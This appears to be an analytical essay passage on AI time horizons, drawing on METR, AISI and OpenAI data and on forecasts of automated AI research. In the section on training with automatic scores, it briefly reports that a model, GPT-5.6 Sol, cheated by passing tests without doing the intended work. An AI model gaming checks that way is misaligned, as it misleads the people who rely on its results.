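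Astra's horizon of about 40 hours on METR's TH2 is 60 to 160 times as long as this one. The tasks differ, and so do the test conditions, since METR lets the model reason in writing and use tools. A comparison between two fields could easily be misleading if testers allowed more written reasoning or tool use in one than in the other.

### AISI's cybersecurity horizons

AISI gives models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Experts were timed doing over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimated the times for the rest.

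Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon was 16 minutes. METR estimated the model's 50% horizon for software at 113 minutes. METR's 80% horizons are generally about a fifth of its 50% horizons, which implies an 80% horizon for software of about 23 minutes. The model therefore seems to have been at a similar level in the two fields, though the comparison is rough because the task suites are so different.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

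For software, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons, starting with o1-preview in late 2024. This is close to the February estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity. Leaving out any single model puts the cybersecurity estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the two fields could well have been growing at the same rate until February.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The limit makes results comparable over time, but it probably holds back newer models more than older ones. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in separate simulations of attacks on company networks, and recent models gained most from the higher limit.

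The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six every time. GPT-5.5 passed five every time, and it passed the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. As with METR's TH1.1, the estimates for the strongest models are extrapolated beyond the range of the tasks.

The matching results for software and cybersecurity are also less independent than they look, because METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks and coding skill helps in both fields.

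### Flat curves in other kinds of work

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied work well beyond these fields. They turned more than 6,000 occupational tasks listed by the US Department of Labor into written exercises and had 41 language models answer them. People with experience of the work then judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits.

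Models did only slightly worse on longer tasks. At an overall success rate of 60%, a task ten times as long had a success rate about 6.6 points lower. In METR's terms, the slope is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, compared with about 0.33 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the data from METR's 2025 paper. METR excludes benchmarks with slopes below 0.25, and by that rule most of this work has no meaningful time horizon.

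A flat curve can also make progress look much faster than it is. Between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, a gain of 0.44 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.08, that gain equals more than five doublings in 15 months, which agrees with the study's reported doubling time of 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.33, the same gain would give a doubling time of about 11 months.

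The problem is even clearer when the judges require answers better than an average worker's. The doubling time then falls to 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, instead of 2.2 to 2.8. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in the success rate, which rose by about eight to ten percentage points a year.

This probably does not mean that length matters only in software, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was almost the same as for the whole survey. The kind of task and how it is judged may matter more than the field. Each exercise contained all the information the model needed, and the model had to answer in at most 700 words, with no files to open and nobody to consult. If people spend much of a 20-hour task gathering information, the model did not have to do that part of the work.

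Errors in the reported task times could also flatten the curve. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR's data, and they consider errors that large implausible.

### How to test for a common trend

Researchers could test for a common trend by running the same models in several fields, with the same success threshold and token budget. They would have to time people in each field under the same rules, including the same rule for counting failures. Before calculating horizons, they should check that longer tasks are harder for models. Each suite would also need long tasks that the best models still fail. Neither AISI's suite nor FrontierMath Tier 4 had such tasks by autumn 2026.

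In mathematics, the most promising source of human solve times is research that has been finished but not published. First Proof already uses such problems. If mathematicians logged their hours as they worked, including time spent on failed approaches, testers could compare models with real research times before the solutions were published. Mathematicians should also log the projects they abandon, since counting only finished proofs would make research look quicker than it is.

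The comparison should also include work that is hard to score automatically, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Similar doubling times in software, mathematics and cybersecurity could reflect training on problems with checkable answers. If horizons for harder-to-score work doubled as fast, that explanation would be much less likely.

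## Whether success on automatically scored tasks carries over to real research and engineering

For most paid work, no program can check whether someone has done it well. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they noted that models still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled computer work, such as a remote assistant's job. Capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but it was unclear what this meant for the real world. OpenAI and Google have since published success rates for their own staff's tasks, which can be roughly compared with benchmark results.

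### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR's 2025 paper lists five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes at length. The invented online shop that sometimes loses an order shows what each of them leaves out:

| METR's tasks | The same repair at a real shop |
| --- | --- |
| A program scores the result | Someone has to decide what should happen to the second customer's payment, and colleagues may disagree |
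| No other agents are involved | The payment company may have to change something too |
| Few tasks limit resources | The engineer may get one hour with a copy of the live database |
| Few tasks punish a single mistake | A bad repair could charge thousands of customers twice |
| The environment rarely changes by itself | Other engineers are editing the same files |

Lee adds that people at work sometimes don't know what needs doing, and that their goals may change along the way. In the contest version of the repair, the organisers have already found that orders are disappearing, decided that this matters and written tests for it, steps that could be half the job at the shop.

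METR's choice of tasks also affects how fast progress looks. METR (2026) says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. A suite built this way will show fast improvement if those predictions are right. Work that nobody expects models to manage soon is less likely to be included, so the suite would barely show slow progress on it.

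### Training on what a program can score

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. With a fast automatic score, such as whether code passes its tests, a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. The choice of a research direction can't be scored this way, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

Benchmark designers and the people who train models both need quick automatic scores, so developers can train most heavily on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Scores may then rise faster than performance on work that is harder to score. Training can also teach a model to pass a test without doing the work the person wanted, as in the cheating METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

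Some evidence suggests that this has affected the measured trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. A fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models no external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

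METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed also comes from scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

Training on automatically scored tasks may still help with other work. An agent that has learned to read error messages and check its own work can use those habits on vague requests as well as precise ones, but how much carries over has to be measured on real work.

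### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's November 2026 report covers the tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

OpenAI determined these numbers differently from METR. Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents. The task lengths are estimates of the human work required, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. The success rates are also estimates, and a task counts as a success only if the agent finished it without human help. An agent that got nearly everything right before a researcher corrected one setting would presumably count as a failure. On the other hand, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes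 that take a lot of effort to correct. If nobody notices these mistakes before the task is scored, the estimated success rate will be too high.

The rates differ widely between kinds of work. This table combines figures from OpenAI with two more, for technical questions and for environments, from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*:

| Task | Success rate |
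| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar.

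Communication is near the top and code near the bottom, almost the reverse of what you'd expect if checkability decided everything. The coding tasks may have been longer, but these rates aren't separated by length, so we can't tell. People may also be quicker to accept a summary for colleagues as good enough than code that has to run on thousands of processors. Either way, being able to test the result doesn't make a job easy for an agent when the code is part of a large system that other people maintain.

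OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and inference code, and agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring and 25% on inference code. If monitoring goes from 50% to 70% of the tasks, overall success rises from 52% to 63% without any change in the agents.

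The mix of requests could also have shifted toward harder ones, since people tend to trust a better tool with harder work. A vague three-hour request counts the same as a precise one, so if the mix did shift this way, the agents improved more than the figures suggest.

OpenAI's September report sorted agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Use of agents grew in all six, but high-level planning remained rare, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Researchers mostly kept planning for themselves, so success rates on delegated tasks provide little evidence of how well agents plan.

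### Nearly half at three hours, 80% at 16 minutes

Naam's task lengths for 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. These figures and the finding that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks can both be true if success falls slowly as tasks get longer.

METR's formula gives estimates of the task lengths at which success would be 50% and 80%. In October, success fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% in the next range. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 170 and 340 minutes, so task length doubles between them. In log-odds, success fell from −0.16 to −0.62, a slope of 0.46 per doubling, which is not far from Claude Opus 4.5's 0.41 on METR's suite. With this slope, the curve crosses 50% at about 133 minutes. Reaching 80% requires halving the task length about three more times, to about 16 minutes.

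The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck. He raised his estimate to allow for faulty requests, but this calculation makes no such adjustment and uses only two points. Still, it shows that the two statements don't conflict.

The same calculation for March gives a much steeper curve:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope per doubling | 0.69 | 0.46 | – |
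| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than the 3.6 months METR reported. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter, which cancelled most of the gain on short tasks.

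Naam's claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening therefore depends a good deal on the success rate used. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months at both the 50% and 80% success rates, the gap would have grown between March and October by about threefold at 80%, but only about 1.5-fold at 50%.

The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in success rates when they come from tasks this long. If agents had completed 15% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in March instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been under six minutes, and it would have nearly tripled by October. Naam bases his own comparison on OpenAI's monthly data from June to October and finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. Google has published data for only one period, so his evidence that the gap is widening comes from OpenAI alone.

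### How much of Naam's gap is real

Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times too long for OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times too long for Google's. The benchmark-based estimates work out to about nine hours and six hours, respectively.

Naam estimated both horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them, using the rule that a horizon doubles with every five points on the index. That rule may not hold for models newer than the ones METR had tested. An error of five points would halve or double the gap.

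METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours in early 2026, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. Mythos Preview is older than the models in OpenAI's October data, so this comparison probably understates the gap. More than tenfold is a safer estimate of the gap at 80% than 33 or 41 times.

Some of that gap comes from the difference between newcomers and insiders, since an estimate made inside OpenAI may describe how long the work would take someone on the team. Naam acknowledges this but puts the difference at about tenfold at most. Dividing the gaps by ten leaves them at 3.3 and 4.1 times. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI performance on benchmarks would then be six to seven months ahead of its performance on real work, instead of a year and a half.

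A tenfold correction may be too large or too small. In METR's small comparison, contractors took about five to 18 times as long as maintainers, and correcting by those factors would leave a gap of 1.8-fold to 6.6-fold at OpenAI. If unfamiliar code instead adds a fixed delay, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer roughly 80 to 110 minutes, and the gap would be around five- or sixfold. These corrections all assume that OpenAI's estimates refer to an insider's time. If they refer to any competent programmer's time, much less correction is needed.

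An 80% success target leaves little room for faulty requests. Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agent's tools sometimes break. If a fifth of the requests were impossible to complete, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%.

This table repeats the October calculation with different shares of hopeless requests, assuming the share is the same at every length:

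| Share of requests nobody could complete | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 min |
| 10% | 3.0 hours | 26 min |
| 20% | 4.1 hours | 44 min |

Naam has adjusted OpenAI's figure for this, and says that uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. The table mostly supports him, since even a 44-minute horizon would be about a twelfth of the nine-hour benchmark estimate. But if there were also a tenfold context gap, almost no difference between benchmarks and real work would remain.

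It also isn't always clear whether a request is faulty. A good colleague who gets an ambiguous request asks what you meant. If agents could do the same but don't, the ambiguity only partly explains their failures on such tasks.

Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can reliably take over inside a company. His claim that benchmarks also badly misjudge how fast that length is growing has weaker support. It depends on a few months of data from one company, whose mix of tasks may have changed during that time, and on a success rate at which small errors have large effects.

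Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful, because a failed attempt can leave a researcher with most of the code written. In one OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. In another, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months, according to iXBT. These choices were hypothetical, but people would be unlikely to answer this way about a tool that only saved them from 15-minute tasks.

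### Tasks that require judgment

Two tasks in METR's November 2026 update, designing AI evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments, come closer to the work that automatic scoring leaves out.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 performed "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. It doesn't explain what the bar was. The most likely reading is that the bar was lower than usefulness, so a proposal might be coherent and feasible enough to pass without testing anything METR wanted to know.

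The improvement over the year is evidence that models are not getting better only at checkable tasks. It is hard to compare with the growth measured on software tasks, however, because a change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time, and other researchers might have graded more strictly or more generously. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

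The philosophical task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a dataset of rated arguments. METR (2026) had used it in September as one of five tasks in a preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, based on ten business days of access before the model's release. Testers can partly check a model's judgment by comparing its scores with the existing ratings, and the models did worse than people.

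Unlike evaluation design, that result is limited by its reliance on human ratings. A model that disagrees with the ratings may have poor judgment, or it may have noticed a flaw that the raters missed. If models one day judge arguments better than the raters, they would lose points on a test like this for correctly disagreeing with them.

OpenAI researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. One said the main idea was his own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. The researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still gave people all the credit, Infobae reports.

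Their accounts come from memory, and it is hard to say who had an idea that emerged from a long conversation. But like METR's results, the accounts show that models had improved by late 2026 and were still behind people in research judgment.

### Code that passes its tests

Even in software, passing the tests can be a weak sign that a job is done. METR found in 2026 that maintainers of software projects rejected agent-written code that had passed automatic tests. Tests check whether a program behaves correctly in the cases their author thought of. Maintainers also care whether they'll understand the code next year and whether it duplicates something the project already has.

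A modest rejection rate can shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose maintainers rejected a quarter of the passing solutions at every task length (an invented figure). An agent would then have to pass the tests two-thirds of the time to get half of its work accepted. On METR's original curve, Claude Opus 4.5 has that pass rate on tasks of about an hour and a half, less than a third of its published 50% horizon of 289 minutes. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions, even an agent that passed every test would only just reach 50%, so there would be no 50% horizon.

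The doubling time could still be correct if the rejection rate and the slope stay the same from one model to the next, since every horizon would then shrink by the same factor. It would be misleading if newer models wrote code that was better at passing tests but no easier to maintain, which could happen if their training rewarded only passing tests.

Rejection isn't always a serious failure, though. Reviewers also send back code written by people, who then fix it and resubmit. An agent that needs ten minutes of comments from a maintainer may still have saved several hours.

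Scientific software has a similar problem, and the stakes are higher. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, most of them in biology. In one, researchers used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. In another, agents wrote a replacement for STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of genetic sequence belong in a genome. The replacement gave the same result as STAR for 99.8% of 10,000 pieces from yeast.

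That comparison was possible because the old program supplied reference answers. The comparison can't show whether the remaining 0.2% matter to a biologist, or whether the old program was right about them. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but couldn't reliably judge whether their results were scientifically correct. As a result, much of the researchers' work shifted from writing code to checking it. These selected case studies don't give a failure rate, but they suggest that people may still have to do the parts of the job that can't be scored automatically.

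### Scoring the same work both ways

The strongest test would apply both kinds of scoring to the same real tasks. A company could draw a random sample of requests before any agent has seen them, so that researchers couldn't choose the ones that suit agents. Someone on the team would estimate how long each request would take. For some requests, a team member and a skilled newcomer would each be timed doing the work, which would measure the context gap directly. Agents would then attempt every request. Reviewers who didn't know whether a person or an agent had done the work would decide whether they could use it and record how long any repairs took.

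The company should keep the sample and run each new model on it, so that the mix of tasks stays the same. If success by the reviewers' standard then grew more slowly than success by automatic tests, Naam would be right that the gap is widening. Developers might train on the sample, so an outside organisation such as METR would have to withhold part of it.

METR has already piloted part of this. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment to a fixed task removes two of the problems with OpenAI's data, because people can't choose different work when they have a better model, and any difference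 in skill between the groups is due to chance.

But a program can measure the script's running time, so the pilot is weak evidence about judgment. METR could repeat it with a task such as planning a series of experiments, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which model had helped. If Fable 5's advantage were about as large on that task, that would be good evidence that progress on checkable tasks carries over. A much smaller advantage would suggest that the benchmarks, and the trends people extrapolate from them, cover a kind of work at which models are improving unusually fast.

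## What the figures support about future growth

The gap between benchmark results and real work affects every date that forecasters take from METR's chart. To get a date, they choose a starting horizon, a doubling time, a success rate and a target task length. The rest is arithmetic:

months to the target = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ starting horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings between the two lengths.

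### From a work week to a work year

A work month of 167 hours is 2.06 doublings above TH2's horizon of about 40 hours, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 5.64 doublings above it. METR plots horizons against release dates, so the projections run from September 2026, when OpenAI started releasing GPT-6 Astra. At the reported TH2 doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach a work-month horizon after about seven months and a work-year horizon after 20. At the seven-month doubling time in METR's 2025 paper, they would take 14 months to reach the first and just under 40 to reach the second.

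Those are 50% horizons on benchmark tasks. METR's 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, so a forecaster who requires 80% success starts from eight hours and needs 2.3 more doublings. One who thinks benchmarks overstate the horizon on real work tenfold starts from four hours and needs 3.3 more. A forecaster who applies both corrections starts from 48 minutes.

| Requirement | Start | Work month (3.6-month doubling) | Work month (7-month doubling) | Work year (3.6-month doubling) | Work year (7-month doubling) |
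| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% success on benchmark tasks | 40 h | April 2027 | November 2027 | May 2028 | December 2029 |
| 80% success on benchmark tasks | 8 h | December 2027 | March 2029 | January 2029 | April 2031 |
| 50% success, tenfold discount | 4 h | April 2028 | October 2029 | May 2029 | November 2031 |
| 80% success, tenfold discount | 48 min | December 2028 | March 2031 | January 2030 | April 2033 |

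All of these dates assume steady exponential growth, yet the dates for reaching a horizon of one work year range from 2028 to 2033. An error in the starting horizon shifts the dates less than an error in the doubling time, because halving the starting horizon delays each date by only one doubling time.

The last row may still be too early. Naam estimated a task length of 16 minutes for 80% success on OpenAI's own tasks, a third of the 48 minutes in the table. Starting from 16 minutes would add another six to 11 months.

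The table also assumes that all horizons grow at the same rate. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that 80% horizons seemed to return to their older, slower growth rate after OpenAI's o3, while 50% horizons kept climbing. If that pattern has continued, forecasts of 80% horizons should use the seven-month columns.

### Choosing the target

A forecaster also has to explain why a particular task length matters. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo had assumed that this required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5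 months to four. At that rate, the lower requirement saves a little over six months, because it removes 1.6 doublings. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the same forecasters doubted that the horizon was a good way to define the target. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

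Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and about 20 for an automated coder. He assumed that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, so the simple calculation gives a date of May 2028. This method doesn't require guessing at a horizon, but the present uplift is hard to measure. If it were only 1.2, close to the 20% gain in METR's later developer study, the date would be about a year later.

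Even an accurate horizon forecast doesn't show how people will use the agents. In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) study whether companies will build software with agents instead of buying it. They start from a doubling time of 129 days but call their projections "an extrapolation, not a forecast of customer switching". In one survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions itself, yet purchased software's share of US investment had grown.

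### Why the line could bend

Growth could speed up because long tasks may require many of the same skills. Someone who can run a one-year project probably already has most of the skills for a two-year one, so later doublings might take less time than earlier ones. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before (the 10% is an invented figure). Models would then reach a work year after 16 months instead of 20. Any number of doublings would fit into 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon by September 2029. A small change in the assumed shape of growth can therefore affect the forecast more than years of data.

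AI could also speed up its own development. *METR Time Horizons* suggested in early 2026 that models might have six-month horizons by early 2028, that these would probably let companies do research about twice as fast, and that growth would then accelerate. In November 2026, when the measured horizon was about a week, METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic. If METR is right, this speed-up came at a much shorter horizon than the post expected.

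The main argument for a slowdown is that companies can't keep giving reinforcement learning a larger share of their computing power. If it started at 10% of all computing power used for training and grew tenfold a year while the total grew 3.5-fold, it would take up the whole total in a little over two years. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that computing power has historically grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons grew before 2024. Its author therefore expected horizon growth to return to its pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027.

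TH2's reported doubling time shows no sign of that return, though METR changed the suite. The Indian Express quotes METR as finding no evidence at Anthropic of "significant bottlenecks" in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months. METR added that it wasn't confident and that its view had changed several times during the study.

A slowdown could take a while to detect. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months right after Astra, the best model of April 2027 would have a horizon of about 83 hours, instead of 167 hours without a slowdown. Estimates for individual models are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so one such result would be weak evidence of a slowdown. By September 2027 the difference would be about threefold, at 131 hours with a slowdown and 403 hours without one.

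### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that took a year in the scenario were taking about 18 months. They later raised their estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included.

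The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The accuracy of the forecast for METR's 80% horizon depends on which prediction you use. Horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error and rose faster. The published graph therefore makes the forecast look much too aggressive, although the underlying model did well on this measure.

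Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research erred in the other direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, he thought it unlikely that models would do one-month tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. He expected most paths to full automation of AI research before then to need a breakthrough that broke the trend. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the table above puts the 80% horizon at one month in December 2027, so the faster trend now leads roughly to the outcome he thought unlikely. At the slower pace, models would reach that horizon more than a year after the start of 2028, and he would still be right.

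Greenblatt has since identified one of his mistakes. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he wrote that he had expected 50% horizons to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. He now puts the ratio at about 20 and thinks well over 100 is plausible. For randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, he estimates horizons a half to a third as long as METR's, with no sign that the gap is growing quickly. This gap is far smaller than Naam's, partly because Naam looks at 80% success. Dividing the horizons by two or three would delay the dates in the table's first row by about four to six months at the faster doubling time, compared with a year if they were divided by ten.

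The forecasts in *Think Fast* for models that answer without written reasoning also seem to have been too cautious. *Think Fast* gave a median forecast of seven minutes by 2028 and expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra, at an estimated 15 to 40 minutes, may already have reached 30. A second calculation in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which leaves out the benchmarks where Astra scored close to the maximum, gives 9.2 minutes, which is also above the 2028 forecast.

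That refutation is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.5's three-minute horizon had an interval from under one minute to 62 minutes, so the older model might already have passed seven minutes. Astra's own estimate also depends heavily on the imaginary benchmarks.

### METR's study of Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, METR tested more directly whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. The team examined test results, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

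Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously reported a factor of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October.

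Lorica reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and that it was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Rodriguez says almost every version of the analysis gave a result near two. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or that its models were less tuned to the tests.

Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently and gets a speed-up of 1.4. He allows for the one-off jump in ability that usually comes with a much bigger training run, like the one that produced Claude Mythos. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

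METR says the index might mislead in either direction. It covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could overstate progress on other work, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast. But METR also notes that AI's mathematics scores haven't been rising much faster, even though models have begun to solve famous open problems, so test scores may understate progress in at least that field.

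METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up as of October 2026. It thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. Part of the public evidence is that the index began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Staff also described how their work had changed, and one told METR that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

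In informal Slack polls, company staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). Outsiders can therefore examine the evidence that test scores are rising faster, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

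Anthropic has promised extra security and monitoring once AI doubles the pace of its research progress. Its August risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, and Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed its threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

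### Spending as a rival explanation

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs, which can make models improve faster even when each researcher is no more productive. Naam notes that their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, because companies also use compute for experiments, most of which never become part of a released model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, focuses on these experiments. He had earlier checked METR's speed-up against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. He disagrees with METR about how much each cause contributed to the speed-up.

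Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour, whether human or AI, and on computing for research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labour alone raises the rate of progress by 46%, and doubling research compute alone raises it by 37%. Doubling both doubles the rate. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test their extra ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%. For example, splitting METR's 80% in the formula's proportions leaves 44% for AI's labour.

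You could still credit AI with some of the extra spending, since better AI researchers made it worthwhile. But the distinction between spending and AI's contribution matters a lot for a forecast, because spending can't keep rising this fast for long, while AI's contribution can grow as the models improve.

### From index points to hours

METR's study measured Anthropic's progress in index points, but forecasters often want task lengths in hours. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the index's growth at about 15 points a year. At that rate, the horizon would double about every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

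The rule comes from METR's horizons, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Nobody has tested the rule beyond the range where METR's older suite gave reliable results.

When the gap between two models is wide, a small error in the rule causes a large error in the estimated horizon. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours. By the rule, a model 15 points higher would have a horizon of 32 hours. The horizon would be 54 hours if a doubling takes four points, and 23 hours if it takes six.

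In a chart Naam mentions, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, uses Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is near METR's work week. But Todd's estimate also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index means the same as a point on Epoch's.

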